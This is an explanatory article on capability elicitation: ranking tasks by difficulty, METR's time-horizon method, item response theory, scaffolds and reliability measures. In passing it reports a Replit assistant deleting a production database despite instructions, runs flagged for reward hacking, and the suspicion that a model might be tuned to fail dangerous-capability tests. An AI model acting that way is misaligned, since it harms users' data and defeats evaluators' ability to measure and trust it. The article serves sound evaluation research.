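# Capability elicitation and measuring where an AI system's competence ends

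## What it means to find the limit of an AI system's competence

Capability elicitation means trying to get an AI system's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It is part of capability evaluation, in which developers and outside testers try to establish which tasks a system can do, how reliably it does them, and at what difficulty it begins to fail. Most of the systems tested are large language models or agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps to do a job.

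A language model's output varies between attempts, so the same system can fail a task once and pass it later. Its results also depend on the software around it and the tester's skill in setting it up, so a failure is sometimes due to poor setup.

### Basic terms

A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. This definition comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A run (a "trial" in the guide) is one attempt by a model at one task. It is judged by what Anthropic calls the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

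A task also has to be one coherent piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. These do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because many workers could divide them up. This matters because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

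A model on its own only produces text. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in a loop. Testing an agent means testing the model and scaffold together, so a weak result may come from either. A capability is therefore what a system can do with a given set of prompts, tools, training and computing budget, and any claim about it needs to state those conditions.

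*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Evaluators observe only performance and have to infer competence from it. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance they observed and the performance that more or better elicitation would achieve. Evaluators can't measure this gap from a test result alone, but if a second team gets much better performance from the same model, that shows there was a gap in the first team's result.

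Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds on repeated attempts at the same or similar tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to define it more broadly. Its definition adds robustness when conditions change, the system's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and a limit on the damage its failures cause.

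### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Some failures have nothing to do with ability. Researchers use "propensity" for what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) draws the same distinction. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) model the difference mathematically in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. In their model, the chance of success on a task rises steadily with capability. As a propensity increases, the chance of success rises and then falls, staying high only within a band that depends on the task.

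The researchers' example is a choice between $10 for certain, a one in two chance of $30, and a one in a hundred chance of $500. The average returns are $10, $15 and $5, so a system that aims for the best average should choose the $30 offer. A risk-seeking system chooses the $500 offer and a risk-averse one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the averages. The researchers could estimate such tendencies from questions made deliberately easy, so that a lack of ability would not affect the answers, and use the estimates to predict behaviour on other tasks. Predictions that combined capability and propensity were more accurate than predictions from either alone.

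When evaluators measure capability, a model's tendencies matter mostly because they cause false failures. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) called a failure "spurious" if a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove it across nearly all tasks. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an unchecked answer with most of the budget unused. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, such as reasoning wrongly about a difficult technical concept or being unable to use information the model read earlier. METR also included a middle category for faults that are easy to correct on one task at the risk of causing problems on others, such as checking every step so carefully that the budget runs out. It described these categories as informed guesswork from experience and had not confirmed them by experiment.

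Under those guidelines, the evaluator fixes spurious failures, or even counts the run as a success, before reporting a score. That is sensible for estimating what the model could do for someone who has trained the refusals out of it. But the score is a poor guide for a customer, because a model that gives up halfway has not done the job.

### The upper and the lower limit

"The limit of a system's competence" can mean two things. Safety evaluators want an upper limit, the most the system could do with good help, while users want a lower limit, the difficulty below which they can trust the system. Setting the upper limit too low understates the danger, and setting the lower limit too high overstates how dependable the system is.

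METR gave three reasons for looking beyond what a model can do as supplied. Someone may steal the model, or download it if the developer publishes it, and then train it further. If the developer releases it widely, many users will try many ways of getting more out of it. An outside evaluator may also suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail the particular tests while leaving most of the underlying ability intact. METR still aimed to measure the capabilities that a plausible amount of further work would bring within reach, rather than a theoretical maximum.

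How much help a model can plausibly get depends on who is using it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, points out in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and computing resources, and so in what they could get from the same model. The institute also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. If that is even roughly right, an evaluator who tries only a few plain prompts can greatly underestimate the model's upper limit.

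A success shows that the system can do the task under those conditions, but a failure doesn't show that it couldn't do the task with better help. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on capability, meaning that the system's upper limit is at least as high as the tests showed. Safeguards must cover at least the capabilities evaluators have seen, and nobody can be certain how much further they need to go.

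For a user, one success is weak evidence that the next run will go well, but a single failure on an easy task is informative. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system, because no human checks its output before it takes effect. They cite an assistant made by the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

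More elicitation is the right way to fix an underestimate of a system's upper limit, but it can make an estimate of the lower limit less accurate. If an expert uses a custom scaffold and chooses the best of ten answers, the resulting score is a reasonable guide to what a determined attacker might achieve. An ordinary user with an ordinary prompt will get worse and less consistent results.

An agent can solve far more tasks at least once than it solves every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. Some of this inconsistency came from how the tasks were worded. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit,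 the share of tasks the agent solved in three out of three runs rose from 45% to 58%.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose an evaluator runs two models on the same ten tasks, ten times per task. Model A solves five of the tasks every time and never solves the other five. Model B solves each task in five of its ten runs. Both models succeed in 50 of their 100 runs.

| | Model A | Model B |
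|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks solved at least once | 5 | 10 |
| Tasks solved in every run | 5 | 0 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues that averages (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded on a given task. A task that the model always or never solves contributes 1, and a task that it solves exactly half the time contributes 0. The measure is designed not to reflect how good the model is, so a model that failed all ten tasks in every run would also score 1.

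The averages alone don't distinguish these models, but the models need different follow-up tests. Running the same ten tasks again on Model A would add little. The evaluator should look at its five failures and first check for a fault in the test. According to Anthropic's guide, when a frontier model never solves a task in many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task. If the tasks are sound, the evaluator should try other tools and prompts on them. If the model still fails, the next step is to write new tasks that fall between the solved and unsolved ones, to find where the model's competence ends and what kind of difficulty causes the failures.

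Model B has solved every task at least once, so these ten tasks cannot show its upper limit, and a safety evaluator needs harder ones. A user needs to find out why half the runs fail, which takes more runs with varied wording and surroundings, and whether a wrong answer is easy to recognise. If it is, Model B may well be the better choice. Provided its runs are independent, it has a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts at a task, whereas Model A gains nothing from a retry. An intruder trying to break into a computer can benefit from retries in this way, since a successful break-in is obvious and one is enough. If nobody can recognise a wrong answer, Model B is hardly usable, and Model A is fine for anyone who has learned which five tasks to give it.

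Real models are a mixture of the two. METR looked at a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

Higher average scores also do not guarantee that a system is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Outcome consistency remained low throughout, and smaller models often equalled or beat larger ones on it. This may be partly because a task that a weak model never solves counts as perfectly consistent. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with a single scaffold for each, and one set was cut to 26 tasks after other researchers found errors in it. The study is good evidence that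 capability and reliability can diverge, but weaker evidence of how much they diverge in general.

### Who does the measuring

Developers test their own models before and after release. They have the fullest access to the models and an obvious stake in the results. Anthropic's guide distinguishes capability tests, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, on which the system should score nearly 100%. Once a system passes most of a capability test, the developer can move those tasks into the regression set, where they measure whether the system still does them reliably rather than whether it can do them at all.

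METR is the best known of the outside evaluators. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of another AI safety nonprofit and had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to a profile in The Indian Express. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. How much an outsider can establish still depends on the developer. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to training data records, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and by METR's account it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The capabilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to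 METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

UK AISI tests models for the British government and does elicitation research on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. It also wrote Inspect, the open-source testing software that METR (2026) used to re-estimate its results for 14 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gathers results from many tests, including some that other groups measured. The figures in its *METR Time Horizons* come directly from METR's analysis, so agreement between the two does not independently confirm either. University groups do much of the work on methods. Rabanser and colleagues are at Princeton, and most of Romero-Alvarado's co-authors are in Valencia and Cambridge.

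### The steps of a measurement

Evaluators differ in their methods, but a full measurement of where competence ends goes through five steps. METR's procedure is a convenient example.

1. Rank the tasks by difficulty. For most of its tasks METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Elicit. METR chooses a scaffold and repairs spurious failures on a small development set, and only then turns to the larger set that produces the score. Without that separation, it could end up tuning the system to the very tasks that are supposed to test it.
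3. Score the attempts. METR makes six independent runs of each task, around a thousand in all. Software and staff flag runs that may involve reward hacking, which is obtaining a passing score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, and several people review the flagged runs.
4. Fit a success curve, which gives the probability of success at each level of difficulty. From it METR reads off a time horizon, the human completion time of tasks at which the curve predicts success at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.
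5. Extrapolate from the tasks in the set to the ones that matter, which may be longer, belong to another field, or lack a clear criterion of success. METR's own tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade them. It warns that most jobs do not consist of tasks like that.

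## Ranking tasks by difficulty

To find where a model's competence ends, an evaluator needs tasks ordered from easy to hard. A score of 60% on an unordered set doesn't show where that is, because the model could have failed the hardest 40% of the tasks or easier ones. A good scale ranks tasks in an order that matches how often AI systems fail them, and lets the evaluator place a new task before any model has tried it. Ideally, equal steps along the scale also represent equal increases in difficulty, so that the evaluator can measure how much better one model is than another.

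Evaluators mostly use four scales: experts' labels, an adjustable parameter in generated puzzles, human completion time, and difficulty estimates based on the models' own results.

### Expert labels

The cheapest method is to ask someone who knows the field to sort the tasks into easy, medium and hard. The expert judges by how much reasoning or knowledge a person would need, but different things may make a task hard for an AI system.

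In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin*, Frigo, Saladino and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about emulated computer networks, using a program to check each answer against the network's actual state. They sorted ten questions into three levels according to the reasoning, abstraction and interaction they thought each required. They ran each question ten times for every combination of ten models, four scaffolds and six networks, for a total of 24,000 runs. The table shows six of the questions, with each model using the scaffold that suited it best.

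| Question | Label | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| How many nodes does the network have? | Easy | Most models answered correctly |
| Which devices have the most IP addresses? | Easy | Llama 3.1: 10%; RNJ-1: 20% |
| Which devices have more than one IP address? | Easy | Llama 3.1: 33%; RNJ-1: 32% |
| Does any name server let others copy its records? | Hard | 98–100% for capable models |
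| What path does traffic take between two machines? | Hard | High for the stronger models |
| What is the minimal list of subnets (address blocks)? | Hard | Kimi K2.5: 80%; Ministral 3: 63%; most small models: under 20% |

Capable models easily answered two of the three questions labeled hard, while weaker models failed two of the four labeled easy. Frigo and colleagues concluded that difficulty depended less on a question's label than on the operation it required. Comparing devices and reducing a set of subnets to the smallest one that covers everything were both harder than labeled.

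The "easy" labels were accurate for the strongest models but wrong for the weak ones, so a label's accuracy can depend on the model being tested. Ten questions are too few to show how common such mismatches are, but they do show how an evaluator could go wrong. Someone who tried only the name-server and traffic-path questions would conclude that a small model had mastered hard network tasks, even though it fails the subnet question.

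### An adjustable parameter

Generated puzzles can be ranked by a number instead of an expert's opinion. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten disks need 1,023. A program can generate the puzzle at any size and check every move, so the evaluator can add another disk when models solve the largest version.

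In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of disks determines the length of the solution, but length is only one source of difficulty. The same short procedure solves the puzzle at every size, so a model that can write and run a program may find ten disks no harder than three. A model that has to write out each move has about 146 times as many chances to make a mistake with ten disks as with three. There is also no standard way to compare the difficulty of ten disks with that of a logic problem with ten clues, so a model's limit on one puzzle is little help in predicting its limit on the other.

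Network size was also meant to control difficulty in the system-administration tests, but it worked badly. Frigo and colleagues examined Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral, with their most elaborate scaffold. It answered questions about direct connections and name servers perfectly even on the largest networks. It reliably traced the path between two machines on all but the most complex network, where it succeeded 10% of the time. On the minimal-subnet question, it succeeded on three networks of intermediate complexity but scored zero on both the simplest and the most complex. The zero on the simplest network is odd enough to suggest a fault in how answers were compared, a possibility the researchers raised. Even without that result, making the network bigger made some questions harder but not others.

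### Human completion time

The time a task takes human experts is the most widely quoted scale of difficulty because it measures a bug fix, a security exercise and a piece of machine learning research in the same familiar units. METR found that this time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A plausible reason is that longer tasks usually have more steps, and according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills any single step required.

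METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and report that a typical task gets about four attempts.

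METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up. The product of the three times is 8 and its cube root is 2, so METR would record the task as taking two hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean suits quantities that differ by multiples, because one very slow person raises it less.

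Some tasks have no reliable human completion time, often because too few people succeeded. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality-assurance test. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's set have such a substitute value. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Its November 2026 update added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than that, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The strongest models fail mainly on long tasks, so measurements of their limits rely heavily on estimated times.

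Such estimates can be far off. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used four language models instead of human testers to estimate how long a typical AI researcher would need for 17 unusual machine learning tasks. The models' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator had made his own estimates for three tasks before seeing the models' answers, and theirs were about three times higher for a low score and eight times higher for a near-perfect one. He had not timed anyone either, so both sets of figures are guesses. METR's estimates should be better because they come from people who know the tasks, but most of the longest tasks have no measured time to check them against.

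### Biases in the human baseline

Even a carefully measured time depends on who did the task and under what conditions. The people METR hires lack the background that an employee has picked up about a project. METR says its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take to do equivalent work in their own job, and that a two-hour task is best understood as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

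Other features of the method make the times too short. Dropping failed attempts removes the people who found the task hardest. If the fourth person in the example above would have finished after eight hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 2.8 hours instead of 2. *WeirdML Time Horizons* points out that METR also let people use language models on one set of machine learning research tasks. This presumably sped them up.

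Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the whole scale depends on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is small, at about four attempts per task, and METR's own description of its contractors shows that they are not typical workers. How much this matters depends on what the scale is used for. If METR's testers were twice as fast as ordinary professionals on every task, every task length and every model's time horizon would be half what it should be. But the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay the same, so a constant bias of this kind would not change the measured rate of growth.

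In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, tested how far this holds in METR's data. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the models' horizons and to the doubling time, the time it takes the leading models' horizons to double.

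The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. With an error of that size, a model with a published horizon of ten hours could have a true horizon anywhere from a little over four hours to 23 hours.

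This is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, which is public. But the pattern is what one would expect from the arithmetic, and it makes it reasonable to trust the growth rate in METR's results more than the number of hours.

The measured growth rate could also be biased if stronger people tend to attempt the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easy ones, compressing the upper part of the scale. Models would appear to improve more slowly than they would on a scale based on the same people throughout. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

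People, like models, fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success threshold of 50% or 80% does not compare a model with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes instead measuring the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This comparison is fairer in principle, but people in METR's tests can fail by giving up or running out of time. A contractor who loses patience with an unfamiliar problem after several hours may be able to solve it at work, and this could explain part of the models' apparent advantage.

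### Item response theory

Two tasks that take a person the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. One might be routine code that takes a while to type, and the other a few lines that depend on a clever idea. Moss argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that METR's method ignores this variation, and that its 80% horizons are therefore too long by roughly a factor of ten.

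Repeated runs also show that human time misses much of what makes a task hard for a model. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if only human time mattered and each run were independent, a model's repeated runs of a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, so something specific to the task, or to the pairing of task and model, determines many of the results before the run begins.

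Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each task directly from who solved it. It comes from educational testing, where the test-takers are students and the items are exam questions. A common version gives the probability of success as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. The task's discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply the probability rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function.

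Take three tasks. Task 1 has difficulty −2, task 2 has difficulty 0, and both have a discrimination of 1. Task 3 has difficulty 1 and a discrimination of 3. The formula gives these chances of success for models of three different abilities:

| | Task 1 (*b* = −2, *a* = 1) | Task 2 (*b* = 0, *a* = 1) | Task 3 (*b* = 1, *a* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 88% | 50% | 5% |
| Ability 1 | 95% | 73% | 50% |
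| Ability 2 | 98% | 88% | 95% |

Task 3 separates the models best, since the chance of success rises from 5% to 95% as ability goes from 0 to 2. Task 1 hardly separates them at all. Task 3 has a higher difficulty than task 2, but its curve is so steep that a model with ability 2 is slightly more likely to solve task 3. When tasks differ in discrimination, their order by chance of success can therefore depend on the model.

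Suppose a new model solves tasks 1 and 2 and fails task 3. To estimate its ability, the evaluator calculates how probable that result would be at each ability level. The probability is 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 42%, at ability 0, about 35% at ability 1, and only 4% at ability 2. It peaks at an ability of about 0.4, which is the best estimate, though three results leave it very uncertain. The evaluator usually doesn't know the difficulties in advance either. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together make the whole table of results most probable, so the method needs many models and many tasks.

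This scale reflects what AI systems find hard, and it needs no human testers. It also has several weaknesses:

- The numbers have no natural unit. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so it makes no sense to call one model twice as able as another.
- A task that every model fails could have any difficulty above a certain point, because the results would look the same. The method is therefore least informative just beyond the limit of the best models.
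- A new task has no difficulty until several models have attempted it, unless the evaluator has some other way to predict it.
- One ability number per model assumes that all models find roughly the same tasks hard. In the network tests, some questions were hard only for the weaker models, which fits the assumption. A question that only the strong models failed would break it.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same family of methods to combine many benchmarks into a single score. Nguyen and Fithian note that leaving out human time lets the index draw on so many tests but makes the score harder to interpret.

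### What a tenfold increase is worth

Nguyen and Fithian combined human time, which has easily understood units, with item response theory, which bases difficulty on the models' actual results. They used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their model jointly estimates each task's difficulty for AI and a curve that converts human time into that difficulty. METR's method assumes that this curve is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian assumed only that difficulty never falls as human time rises, and fitted the curve's shape to the data.

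The curve was close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those times, a task that takes a person ten times as long as another is hardly any harder for an AI system.

The flat stretch matters for any claim of tenfold progress. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of three-minute tasks and 45% of thirty-minute tasks. A successor that does five percentage points better on everything will reach 50% on the thirty-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon will be ten times as long. But a model with a thirty-minute horizon that succeeds on only 20% of five-hour tasks has to improve by thirty points on those tasks for its horizon to grow tenfold. The two jumps look identical on METR's chart, though the second takes a much larger improvement. (The percentages are invented, but Nguyen and Fithian also compare the jump from 3 to 30 minutes with the jump from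 30 minutes to 5 hours.) A tenfold longer horizon therefore describes how long the tasks take humans, and how much more capable the model has become depends on where on the scale it started.

The correction changed the estimates most for six older systems, from around the time of GPT-4 (2023), with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these systems' new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons over time, since their model does not use release dates.

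They tested the new curves on groups of tasks held back from the fitting. The curves predicted success better than METR's straight line on all twelve measures they used, although for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. They took the human times as given, so their analysis does not address the errors that ErnestScribbler examined.

Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability scores from their model without converting them back into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

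Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks longer than those in METR's set, which go up to about 30 hours. It could flatten again, in which case horizons would rise sharply after a modest improvement, or it could steepen, in which case horizons would barely rise despite real progress. The relationship may also be weak outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which the time humans take on a task was a weak predictor of AI success on video-understanding tasks and on a broad range of economically relevant work.

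Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that evaluators can't currently say whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment, because no measure of AI capability has steps that each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming. That seems right for capability in general. It is less of an obstacle to finding a model's limit, because an evaluator who wants to know which tasks a model fails needs the tasks in the correct order but doesn't need equal steps between them.

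### Rating what a task demands

The difficulties of the network questions make more sense if each question has several kinds of difficulty. Tracing a path through a network takes specialist knowledge, which language models have plenty of. Finding the minimal list of subnets takes both specialist knowledge and a careful search for redundancy. A single scale combines these into one number, and an expert who sees that both questions need training in networking will rate both as hard.

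*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates each task on eighteen scales, each measuring one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale has a rubric that describes what tasks look like at each level, starting from 0 for tasks that make no such demand. A language model uses the rubrics to assign the levels, which makes it practical to rate thousands of tasks. Each task then has a profile of levels. The traffic-path question might get a 4 for specialist knowledge and a 2 for logical reasoning, and the subnet question a 3 for knowledge and a 4 for reasoning.

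The evaluator can then build a matching profile for a model. For each kind of demand, they find the level at which the model's success rate falls to 50% and take that as the model's ability of that kind. To limit the effect of the other demands, they use tasks on which those demands are no higher than the one they are measuring. Comparing a task's profile with the model's can suggest why the model failed, and Zhou and colleagues also used the profiles to predict results on tasks the models had not yet tried.

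Because the rubrics describe a task's content and not anyone's results, the evaluator can rate a new task before running it and can rank a task that no model has solved. But the ratings are judgements, like the labels in the network tests, and a rater can apply a rubric consistently and still miss the feature that makes a task hard. A language model used as a rater may also miss the same difficulties as the models under test. The evaluator can check for such errors by comparing the ratings with the models' results. If models keep failing tasks that have low ratings on every scale, a rubric is missing or the rater has misread the tasks.

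## Eliciting a model's best performance

Once the tasks are in order of difficulty, the evaluator has to choose the instructions, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and scaffold. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) counts such choices as part of the test. Removing the pictures from a puzzle game, or letting an agent run commands directly, makes a different test even though the task is the same. A raw score therefore describes a particular model in a particular setup, and the same model may score very differently in another.

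### Methods in rising order of cost

Rewriting the prompt takes very little work. A better prompt can clear up an ambiguous instruction, prevent a needless refusal, or get the model to check its work before submitting it. But a new prompt can also reveal part of the solution. If an evaluator watches a model fail a puzzle and adds "look for symmetry" to the instructions, the next score partly measures the evaluator's insight. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the nonprofit ARC Prize's puzzle games of the same name, includes the one short prompt that every model received. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win, and explains what happens to its reply, but gives no advice on strategy.

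Tools let a model look things up or run a calculation instead of working it out in text. They can inflate a score by doing what the test was meant to measure, and a web search may find the published answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an extra experiment where OpenAI's model could write and run code during the games. In one maze-like game, it wrote a maze solver, then added combat rules and a model of the moving patrols. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

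Many recent models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and the evaluator can raise the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. More reasoning gives the model room to plan and catch mistakes, but a higher limit may also let it succeed by trial and error. ARC-AGI-3 guards against this by counting the model's actions in the game and scoring each level as the square of the ratio of human to model actions. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it scores 1%.

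Eliciting a model's best performance can also be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run with ARC Prize's standard scaffold cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. A score from such an expensive run is good evidence of what the model can do, but many users would not pay that much.

Giving a model several attempts and selecting the best one can raise its score without improving any single attempt. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An evaluator who uses the answer key to find the successful attempt has information that a user won't have, unless the user can find it another way, such as by running a program that tests the finished code. The GPT-5 agent's 78% on desktop tasks is this kind of score, since it counts every task the agent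 solved at least once in ten runs. Choosing the most common answer doesn't require a key, but it helps only where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

A more elaborate scaffold can store what the model has learned, split up a long task and recover from errors. It can also contain its designer's solution to the task. To demonstrate an extreme case, ARC Prize released a scaffold that scores 100% on its public games by replaying recorded human moves, so the model contributes nothing.

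ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of its public games, then tested the scaffolds on the other public games. With one scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success on the games the designers had seen does not carry over to new ones. But neither of these two games was among the three used to build the scaffolds, so the scaffold did carry over to at least one new game, though not reliably.

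UK AISI lists elicitation setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work or debate the answer. These groups may catch errors that a single copy would miss, but they also use several times as much compute and in effect get several attempts at the task. To find out whether the discussion helped, the evaluator has to compare the group with a single agent given the same total compute.

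When a scaffold revises itself between attempts, a higher score can also come from the extra attempts rather than the revisions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing self-revising scaffolds with one that gets repeated attempts but never changes. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, revising the scaffold still brought a clear benefit.

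Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the work, is the only one of these methods that changes the model. It needs access to the model's weights or a training service from the developer. A small amount can remove refusals or teach the model the format a tool requires. With larger amounts, it is hard to tell whether the training brought out an existing capability or created a new one. If the examples include the test tasks, the model may just memorise the answers.

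### How much difference elicitation makes

UK AISI still compares the gain from better elicitation to the gain from five to twenty times more training compute. That comparison comes from Davidson and colleagues in 2023 and describes the models of that time. Recent measurements are hard to reduce to one multiplier because the gain varies so much from task to task.

*Harness-R1* (2026) tried to improve the performance of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model by current standards, by training another model to read the records of Qwen's failed runs and edit the scaffold's code in response. It also tested the edited scaffold on a version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned for the tasks.

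| Setup | Household tasks in a text game | Online shopping | Database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default scaffold | 40.6% | 31.2% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| Edited scaffold | 53.2% | 42.2% | 65.3% | 53.6% |
| Edited scaffold and fine-tuning | 84.0% | 43.0% | 65.7% | 64.2% |

An evaluator who stopped at the default scaffold would have reported less than half of the performance the model could reach on household tasks, but would have been nearly right about database queries. Almost all the benefit of fine-tuning was on the household tasks. The edited scaffold improved the average but lowered success on one of the six types of household task from 47.5% to 39.3%.

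Models can now write their own scaffolds, but the results vary widely. In each of 27 runs in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), a frontier model wrote a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, played five development games with it, and revised all of its code twice. The finished scaffolds scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum, and revisions did not reliably help on other games or preserve what already worked. Some of that range presumably reflects differences between the models, but if an evaluator lets a model build its own scaffold only once, the score may be far below what a second try would give.

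### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines made elicitation a procedure that another team could check. The procedure relies on distinguishing spurious failures, which are easily fixable, from real ones.

1. Start with basic elicitation. The evaluator trains the model at least lightly to follow instructions and use tools, and provides the best scaffold available. This should include a command line, room to reason, and some way to handle tasks too long for the model to hold in its working memory. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.
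2. Work through the failures on a development set. The evaluator finds the main causes, tries to fix them and runs the tasks again. This stage ends when the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure and either all the other major causes or the five most important ones, provided that new kinds of failure are now appearing.
3. Run the separate test set. The evaluator may still repair spurious failures here or count those runs as successes, but real failures stand.
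4. Look for warning signs. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the evaluator has tuned the system to those particular tasks. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a well-known model to see whether the score is plausible.
5. Write a report. It explains why each imperfect run fell short, and the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the performance dramatically.

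METR's middle category contains failures whose fixes might cause problems on other tasks. The evaluator can treat these failures as spurious, or make a reasonable attempt to fix them on the development set and then count any that remain in the test set.

METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could do this work within a month, much of it spent reading records of runs. It also acknowledges that the result can be too low if evaluators miss easily fixed faults, and too high if they wrongly treat real failures as spurious.

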